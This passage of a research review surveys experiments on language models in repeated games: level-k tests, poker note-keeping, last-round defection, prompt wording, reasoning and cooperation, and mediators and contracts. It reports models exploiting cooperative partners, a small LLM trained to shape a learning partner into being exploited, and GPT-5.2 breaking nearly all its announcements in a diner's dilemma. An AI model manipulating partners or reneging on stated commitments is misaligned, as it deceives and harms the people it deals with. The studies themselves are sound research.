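These results come from one game with two options, and the tests of GPT-5.4's beliefs used a few dozen short matches in which it was not a player. Xie and colleagues conclude that better play is evidence of adaptation, and they call for games in which belief-based reasoning and simpler habits lead to different moves.

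### A described opponent and an inferred one

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) also compares using information about an opponent with inferring that information. In level-k theory, a level-0 player doesn't think about others, and a player at each higher level gives the best response to the level just below. Familiar games make it hard to tell reasoning from recall. Zhang and Sarkar cite work by Nie and co-authors in which models did far worse when random payoff tables replaced named games.

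They therefore built a new game and modified three known ones so that nearly every level up to ten has its own move. In one of these games, each player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it. Asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent earns a bonus of 24, and asking for exactly 1 less earns 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

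The prompt either described how deeply the opponent reasons or let the model look up thirty of its past moves. The table gives the range of accuracy across Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, using the least noisy of three sets of past moves:

| Game | Described opponent | Opponent inferred from past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
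| Five players in a ring, each asking for an amount | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Two players claiming shares of 20 | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest figure for described opponents in every game. It computed each best response correctly but usually stopped one level short.

Zhang and Sarkar interpret the drop in the second column as a failure of inference, but noise in the past moves could explain much of it. In the game of claiming shares, if the two claims add up to more than 20, the lower claimant gets 80 per cent of their claim and the other gets nothing. Level 0 claims 20, level 1 claims 19 and level 2 claims 18. Under the study's formula, a noisy level-1 opponent claims 19 less than half the time and often claims 18, 17 or 16. Against this opponent, the supposedly correct reply of 18 usually earns nothing, and claiming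 15 earns almost twice as much on average. A model could therefore interpret the past moves well and still score zero.

In the first game, by contrast, a level-1 opponent asks for 68 more than nine times in ten. A model can succeed by finding the most common number and subtracting 2, without modelling the opponent's beliefs.

Some reasoning traces included sentences about the opponent's beliefs, such as "the opponent expects me to choose X". All four models were more accurate in those trials, but they may have written such sentences mostly in easier trials. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, was right in 21.4 per cent of trials with such sentences and 10.4 per cent of the rest. Zhang and Sarkar also claim that better models wrote them more often, but their figures don't support this. Sonnet 4.6 wrote them in only 6 per cent of trials, the lowest share of the four, but had the highest overall accuracy,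 about 21 per cent compared with 17 or 18 for the others.

### Poker players who keep notes

*Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) uses poker to look for evidence that models reason about how their opponents see them. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played up to 100 hands in each of twenty sessions. There were four conditions, with five sessions in each, which varied whether the agents could keep a file of notes between hands and whether they received advice on strategy.

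Lin and Hou graded the notes on a scale from 0 to 5, similar to the five explanations above. Level 1 notes contain a frequency, such as how often an opponent folds, and level 2 notes contain a label, such as "aggressive player". Level 3 notes contain a prediction of what an opponent will do in a given situation, and level 4 notes contain a plan based on the prediction. Level 5 notes include the opponent's view of the agent, as in "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through".

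Agents with notes reached levels 3 to 5, and agents without notes stayed at 0 in all ten sessions. Lin and Hou conclude that persistent memory is necessary and sufficient for this behaviour. But these levels were graded from the notes, and the agents without notes were not allowed to create any files, so they could have reasoned about their opponents during a hand and still received a 0.

Claude Sonnet 4 also did the grading. GPT-4o regraded 127 sets of notes and gave the same level to 79.5 per cent of them. This suggests the grades describe the notes fairly reliably, but it doesn't show that the notes describe the opponents accurately. Only 31 of the 56 labels that agents gave their opponents pointed in the right direction, which is no better than chance. Agents did tend to give bolder labels to opponents who played more unusually.

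Agents with notes followed a standard chart of starting hands in 67 per cent of decisions, compared with 79 per cent for agents with only the strategy advice. So the notes, or the invitation to write them, probably affected play. A sentence about what an opponent "knows" is weaker evidence of theory of mind than this change in play, because poker books contain many such sentences and a model can repeat them from memory.

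### Is it enough to respond well?

Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers should define theory of mind by what it achieves. A correct prediction is of little use if it doesn't affect behaviour, and tests designed for people miss this problem because people usually act on what they predict. They also argue that it doesn't matter whether a player has an explicit model of the other's mind. In reinforcement learning, methods that learn such a model and methods that don't can represent the same behaviour, so a definition that requires an explicit model would confuse the ability with one way of achieving it.

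People who have to deal with these systems have a practical reason to agree. A negotiator loses the same amount of money to a model whether it inferred the negotiator's beliefs or only counted past concessions.

The objection is that this definition is too broad. In Riemer and colleagues' own experiment, the simple learning program that adapted best used little more than a table of previous moves and results. Xie and colleagues' trained Qwen model earned more points, but its belief reports remained worse than a constant guess. The mechanism matters for predicting how a player will behave in a new situation. When the opponent learns something new, a player that tracks beliefs can adjust before the opponent's next move, but one that has only counted moves will be wrong.

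A defender of the functional definition can reply by making the test harder, using more varied opponents. With enough variety, players that rely on counting or habit will eventually lose points, and only those that respond to their opponents' beliefs will keep doing well. The games Xie and colleagues propose, which separate beliefs from habits, would also serve this purpose. The two sides then disagree less about what evidence to collect than about whether current games are varied enough to provide it.

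Regret also assumes that the player wants as many points as possible, a problem that harder games don't solve. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adapted badly to the generous partner in de Melo and colleagues' experiment, because it always cooperated in the last round. But it may have understood the partner and preferred to cooperate.

### Theory of mind in the last round

Riemer and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much a task requires adapting to a partner. They take two partners drawn at random and calculate how much a player would lose by using the best response to one against the other. In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, the loss is zero because defecting is the best response to every partner. Last-round defection is therefore not evidence of theory of mind, even on the functional definition.

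Identifying the partner can raise a player's score well above what it would get by guessing over a whole ten-round game. Suppose the partner is equally likely to be always-cooperate or tit-for-tat. Constant defection is the best plan against always-cooperate and earns 50 points, but it earns only 14 against tit-for-tat. The best plan against tit-for-tat is to cooperate until round ten and then defect, which earns 32 against either partner. Using the wrong plan loses 18 points whichever partner it is. A player that plans for a randomly drawn partner uses the wrong plan half the time, so it loses 9 points on average, or 0.9 per round. A model that avoids this loss has functional theory of mind as Riemer and colleagues define it. On the stricter definition, which requires attributing beliefs to the partner, the model has only classified its partner, since neither program has beliefs.

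In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 defected in the last round against partners it expected to cooperate. That forecast doesn't establish theory of mind, because GPT-5.2 could have based it on the partners' past choices alone.

An experimenter could test whether a model uses its partner's beliefs by giving the partner a false one. Suppose a game lasts ten rounds and the model knows this. The partner copies the model's previous move but defects in the round it believes to be the last. In one version the partner correctly believes that the game lasts ten rounds, and in the other it believes that the game lasts twelve. The model knows what the partner believes. With the standard payoffs, the model should first defect in round nine in the first version and in round ten in the second. Its own knowledge of the end and the record of the first eight rounds are the same in both versions,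 so a consistent difference in when it first defects would show that it was using the partner's belief.

A similar game could test whether the model considers what the partner expects of it. The partner defects from one round before it expects the model to, and otherwise copies. Before the game, the partner sees records of the model's earlier games, which either all end in a defection in round ten or show cooperation throughout. A model that works out what the partner will expect should first defect in round eight after the records of defection and in round ten after the records of cooperation.

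## What makes a model more or less likely to exploit its partner?

Gemini 3 Flash cooperated much less in the last round of Affonso's games, but mostly kept cooperating with the generous partner in de Melo and colleagues' study. So whether a model exploits its partner must depend partly on the situation. Researchers have varied the instructions, the payoffs, the amount of reasoning, the partners in training and the rules of the game. Few of these studies included a known last round, so most of their evidence is about exploitation in general.

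### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues added a single sentence to their neutral prompt and left the rest unchanged. They tried nine sentences, and again asked for an opening move and for replies to an invented previous round. The case after mutual cooperation is the most informative, because a player who defects there turns on a partner who has just cooperated. The table gives the number of times out of 50 that each model kept cooperating:

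| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| "Think about winning." | 0 | 9 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | 0 | 12 | 15 | 50 | 50 |
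| "Play like a pro." | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Any of the four cooperative sentences | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When instructed to exploit, all five models defected after every outcome. The only cooperation was in the opening round, where GPT-5 cooperated 7 times out of 50 and Llama 11 times.

Models were told either to outscore their partner or to maximise their own points, in a game that the prompt described as lasting "several rounds", with no stated end. Always defecting suits the first goal because a player who does so never scores less than its opponent, but it loses points against a partner who retaliates. Claude Sonnet 4 defected constantly under both instructions, and Gemini and GPT-4o did so almost as consistently. Only GPT-5 nearly always defected when the aim was to outscore its partner but kept up mutual cooperation when the aim was to maximise its own points. Some of the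 defection in experiments that ask for maximum points may therefore come from models that treat the game as a contest.

The cooperative sentences ranged from "Think about fair outcomes" to "Be a saint". Given any of them, all five models cooperated in the opening round and after mutual defection, but they differed in how they responded to a partner who had just exploited them. When told "Be a saint", four models always cooperated with such a partner, and Llama never did. Claude and GPT-4o also always did so when told "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit", so an opponent could earn 5 points against them in every round.

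Pal and colleagues did not try these sentences in their ten-round games, so we don't know whether an appeal to fairness would have stopped GPT-5 from defecting in round ten. The two selfish goals no longer conflict in that round, because defecting is the best move both for beating the partner and for earning points.

### Lessons from shorter games

A model can also receive advice based on earlier play. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), groups of four models played a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. Some groups first played a series of shorter games, beginning with three-round prisoner's dilemmas. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers placed at the start of the next prompt.

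The groups with the full series of lessons earned an average of 153.6 tokens in the ten-round game, compared with 211.7 for groups that had played no earlier games. In 62 per cent of the reasoning traces, the models expected defection based on the earlier games. One DeepSeek agent cited those games as its reason for defecting in round one. When the researchers kept the games but replaced the lessons with generic advice such as "Consider your options carefully", this expectation appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of traces and average earnings rose to 251.1 tokens.

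The wording of the lessons, rather than the short games themselves, therefore lowered the models' earnings. It is less clear that the lessons made the models contribute less. Madmoun and Lahlou report a cooperation rate of 0 per cent with both kinds of lesson, and if nobody contributed anything, only punishment could have made the earnings differ.

### Payoffs and the chance of another round

Pal and colleagues also varied how much a player gains by defecting. Mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, cooperating with a defector earned 0, and defecting earned x points more than cooperating, whatever the partner did. Cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is worthwhile, by the threshold formula for random horizons, if the chance of another round is at least x/10. That threshold is 10% at x = 1 and 90% at x = 9.

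The size of the temptation hardly affected whether the models broke off mutual cooperation. For x from 1 to 9, the five models defected once in 2,250 answers after mutual cooperation. The temptation had more effect on whether they started cooperating or returned to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in the opening round 46 times out of 50 at x = 1 and 5 times at x = 9. After exploiting its partner, GPT-5 resumed cooperating 32 times at x = 1 and between 6 and 13 times when x was 7, 8 or 9.

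Shortening the expected game had a similar effect with the standard payoffs. As the stated chance of ending after each round rose from 1 to 50 per cent, Gemini's opening cooperation fell from 49 to 10 out of 50, but it still cooperated 44 times after mutual cooperation. These models seldom defected against a cooperative partner while the game might continue, whereas GPT-5 defected in a known last round.

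Claude Sonnet 4 played the same strategy at every stated chance of the game ending. It defected only when its partner had just exploited it, and cooperated otherwise, including after mutual defection. This gives a partner a reason to always defect. The partner gets 5 points in round one, both get 1 in round two when Claude retaliates, and the cycle repeats when Claude cooperates again in round three. The partner averages 3 points a round, the same as for steady cooperation, while Claude averages 0.5. If the game can end at any time, the partner does slightly better than with steady cooperation because the 5 comes before the 1. So Claude's strategy is a Nash equilibrium in an endless game but not in one with any chance of ending.

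### Does more reasoning make models less cooperative?

Two 2025 papers, Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* and Guzman Piedrahita and co-authors' *Corrupted by Reasoning*, reported that reasoning models cooperated less in social dilemmas. Both linked reasoning to free-riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions without making any. Later experiments suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on the model's goal and on whether it can gain by cooperating.

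*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in four social dilemmas, first as single rounds with no further help. All the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, did so with reasoning switched on or off. Only the older GPT-4o differed, cooperating about half the time in three of the four games. So models can defect without reasoning at length. But every model had been instructed to maximise its own points, and in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the only correct answer to that instruction. The result shows that the models could find that answer, but it is poor evidence of what they would do without the instruction.

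Zhu and colleagues compared four "chat" models with four "reasoning" models in their donation game, in which partners never meet twice. In some versions, a player who was given or refused a donation could post a public message about the other player. The two groups differed most when the prompt stated the exact number of rounds. The reasoning models then mostly refused to donate, even with public messages. Some chat models donated often, although a self-interested player has no reason to donate in a game with a known end.

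When the prompt said the rounds would continue indefinitely, public messages could make donating worthwhile. Reasoning models then donated about 85 per cent of the time on average, and chat models about 87 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.1 donated every time in its thinking mode and 94 per cent of the time in its ordinary mode. Reasoning therefore did not reduce cooperation in general, but it was associated with less cooperation when donating could not benefit the donor.

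Two features of the study weaken even that conclusion. The reasoning group includes Qwen3-235B-Instruct, although Tewolde and colleagues class a smaller Instruct model from the same family as non-reasoning. An optional part of Zhu and colleagues' prompt told the models to use backward induction when the end was known, so a model that defected after reading this may not have found the argument by itself.

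The capable Claude models are the clearest evidence that reasoning does not always lead to exploitation. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned at length and still cooperated with the generous partner to the end, while GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round. Reasoning can show a model that defecting earns more, but the model's goal determines whether it then defects.

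### Do exploitative strategies spread?

If users switch to whichever model earns the most, exploitative models might replace cooperative ones. Researchers study this with evolutionary tournaments, in which more successful strategies gain copies at the expense of less successful ones. Willis and co-authors (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe aggressive, neutral and cooperative strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turn them into programs. The programs competed until one attitude had taken over the population. According to Pal and colleagues' review of the study, the aggressive strategies rarely won. However, when the prompt used the language of game theory, GPT-4o wrote better aggressive strategies than Claude, which made an aggressive outcome more likely.

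Pal and colleagues ran fifteen tournaments among the strategies they had inferred for their five models, and Claude Sonnet 4's strategy won twelve. Its leniency did little harm because the other four strategies almost never broke off mutual cooperation, but a population that included a constant defector would have been a harder test.

The outcome also depends on whether the game is repeated. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of each model and simulated 1,000 steps in which models with higher payoffs grew more common. They scaled payoffs so that 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 the result when everyone cooperates. The average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 in single-round games, but rose from 0.59 to 0.99 in repeated games with an 80 per cent chance of another round.

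A known end should eventually reverse the second result, as in Nachbar's simulations, but Tewolde and colleagues did not test this.

### How learning to adapt can lead to cooperation

Unlike a tournament, which selects among existing strategies, training can produce new ones. When two simple learning programs train against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, they usually end up defecting. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this without rewarding the players for cooperating.

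The players were small neural networks, not chat models, and they learned only from this game. They chose each move from the record of the game so far. Each played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed rule drawn at random. The rule set the probability of cooperating in the opening round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The players had to work out from the moves what kind of partner they faced.

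Weis and colleagues explain the result as a chain of steps, and tested each one separately:

1. They trained a player against the fixed rules alone. No single reply works against all of them, so the player learned to identify its partner during the game and switch to the best response. Its network stayed the same during a game, and only the record it was responding to changed.
2. They froze this player and trained a new one against it. The new player learned extortion: it behaved in such a way that cooperating was the adaptive player's best response, and kept the larger share of the points for itself.
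3. They then trained two extortionate players against each other. Each pushed the other to adapt by cooperating more within a game. Training reinforced this change, and both became cooperative.

The second step may seem odd, since adapting to a partner ought to be an advantage. Press and Dyson (2012) had shown how a fixed rule can turn it into a weakness. With the standard payoffs, one of their extortionate rules cooperates with these probabilities:

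| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| The partner exploited the extortioner | 1/2 |
| The extortioner exploited the partner | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against this rule, a partner who always defects gets 1 point a round. A partner who always cooperates averages 1.91 points, while the extortioner averages 3.73. An adaptive partner will find that cooperating earns more points and will accept the smaller share. Nobody can extort a player who always defects, because such a player doesn't respond to the incentive.

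Two copies of this fixed rule would do badly together, because once both defected in the same round, neither would ever cooperate again. Weis and colleagues' players avoided this because they were still adapting to each other.

When the researchers combined all the steps in one mixed training programme, the players reliably learned to cooperate. They learned to defect if the researchers told them at the start who their partner was or trained them only with other learners. Both changes remove the need to identify a partner during the game, which supports the explanation.

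Every game lasted 100 rounds, but Weis and colleagues treat this as an approximation of an endless game because their networks, like Neyman's machines, are too small to single out the last round. A larger network might learn to defect in round 100, and the cooperation before it could then unravel. Weis and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since they also adapt to their prompts and train on varied material.

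### Steering a partner's learning

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested two copies of Google's Gemma 2 2B, a very small language model, in games of twenty rounds. Each copy gave its move as a single letter. When both updated their weights after each game to earn more points, they ended up defecting against each other and earning 1 point a round each.

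The researchers then turned one copy into a "shaper". Its partner still updated after every game, but the shaper updated only after every five games, and its goal was to maximize its total score over those five. It also received a running count of earlier outcomes. It could therefore gain from a move that lost points in one game if that move taught its partner to cooperate in later ones.

After training, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round, close to the maximum in this version of the game, and its partner averaged 0.10. During training, the shaper first sharply reduced its cooperation, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. It did about equally well against partners that initially cooperated 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time.

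This is worse for the partner than Press and Dyson's extortion, where the victim does better by cooperating than by defecting. This partner could have raised its score from 0.10 to at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper exploited a weakness in how its partner learned. Perhaps the partner had almost stopped defecting, so it had few chances to discover that defecting would raise its score.

Shaping can also benefit the partner. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, the shaper taught its partner to cooperate too, and the partner earned 2.86 points a round instead of 1. In both cases, shaping requires a partner that keeps training on the results of its games. A model with fixed weights cannot be shaped this way, although it may still adapt to the record in its prompt.

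### Mediators and contracts

Changing the rules can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. Tewolde and colleagues compared several such arrangements in the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. The payoffs in the table are averages over the four games, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the prediction of game theory for selfish players in a prisoner's dilemma:

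| Arrangement | Average payoff | After the simulated selection | Can it support cooperation in a known last round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 | No |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 | No |
| New partners, who see a player's recent record | 0.32 | Not calculated | Only if the record still matters afterwards |
| The same, plus the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated | Only if the record still matters afterwards |
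| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 | Yes, if someone enforces it |

A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates their move to it, following a rule that everyone knows. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. With the standard payoffs, if my partner delegates, I earn 3 points by delegating too and 1 by defecting on my own. If my partner defects, I earn 1 either way. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, even when no rounds remain.

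A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 3 points. The defector then keeps 2 points instead of 5, which is less than the 3 for mutual cooperation. The cooperator gets 3 instead of 0. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the partner does.

The models played only one round under a mediator or contract, so they always knew they were in the last round. The results are experimental evidence that mediators and contracts can work in a last round, although the models had no earlier relationship to exploit. The models also had to propose the mediators and contracts and vote on them. In most of the games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The weaker models then had trouble delegating to the chosen mediator. GPT-4o often failed to do so and averaged 0.24 with a mediator,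 compared with 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller form of reputation, mediators and contracts can all support cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation require another round to always be likely enough for retaliation to remain a threat. Constant defection is still an equilibrium, so the theorem does not predict the large differences in the table, which are purely experimental results.

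In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated about as much when the chance of another round was 70 per cent as when it was 90 per cent. They may still have taken the game's expected length into account. With this study's payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent, so theory predicts no difference between 70 and 90 per cent.

### Reputation and gossip

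When players have reputations, a player who exploits one partner can be punished by others instead of by that partner. The models in Tewolde and colleagues' study used reputation poorly. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, although a good reputation is then worth less. The low payoffs therefore don't seem to result from accurate selfish calculation.

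Gossip worked better in Zhu and colleagues' donation game. The recipient wrote a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Without messages, six of the eight models never donated, and the most generous, GPT-4o Mini, donated 36 per cent of the time. With messages, donation rates ranged from 60 to 100 per cent. The models also learned to give less to a player who always defected. Replacing the messages with a 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation unless the researchers told the models what the numbers meant.

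The prompt described these games as endless, but the reported scores imply that each stopped after eight rounds. The models didn't know this, so the eight-round limit gave them no reason to defect.

In a known last round, a good record is worth protecting only if later partners will see it. Suppose a player in round ten of ten can gain 2 points by defecting. With probability q, the player will later start another ten-round game with someone who has seen the record. A clean record will lead to ten rounds of mutual cooperation, worth 30 points, and a betrayal will lead to ten rounds of mutual defection, worth 10. Defecting now lowers the player's expected later score by 20q points, so cooperating is better if q is above one tenth.

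But if everyone knows that the second game will be the last, a clean record has no value at the end of that game, and backward induction applies again. A clean record keeps its value only if no player can be sure which interaction is the last. This remains theoretical for language models, because neither Tewolde and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues let a record follow a player from a game with a known end into another game.

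### Messages between players

In a study by Madmoun and Lahlou, models cooperated more when they could send one word before playing a four-player stag hunt. In this game, hunting stag pays the most if everyone does it, and hunting hare is the safe choice. Groups of four different models never hunted stag without messages, but did so 96.7 per cent of the time with them. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model families, messages raised the rate of stag hunting from 52.2 to 100 per cent.

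A message is enough for cooperation in this stag hunt because nobody gains by breaking a promise to hunt stag if the others keep theirs, even in the last round. In a public goods game, a player can gain by promising to contribute and then keeping the tokens. When Madmoun and Lahlou allowed messages in their ten-round version with punishment, contributions rose from 48 to 71 per cent, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. They explain that players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

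In another version, the researchers multiplied the shared pot by 4.0 instead of 1.6, and messages raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent. With four players, each token then returns exactly one token to the person who contributed it, so the messages did not have to overcome any temptation to hold tokens back. Earnings rose by only 5 per cent, which is puzzling because such an increase in contributions should have raised them by about half before any punishment.

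Madmoun and Lahlou give no separate results for the last round. In theory, a non-binding message cannot make a selfish player cooperate in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting still earns more and no one can punish the lie. The same temptation exists in every round of Shi and colleagues' diner's dilemma, where GPT-5.2 went back on nearly all of its announcements.
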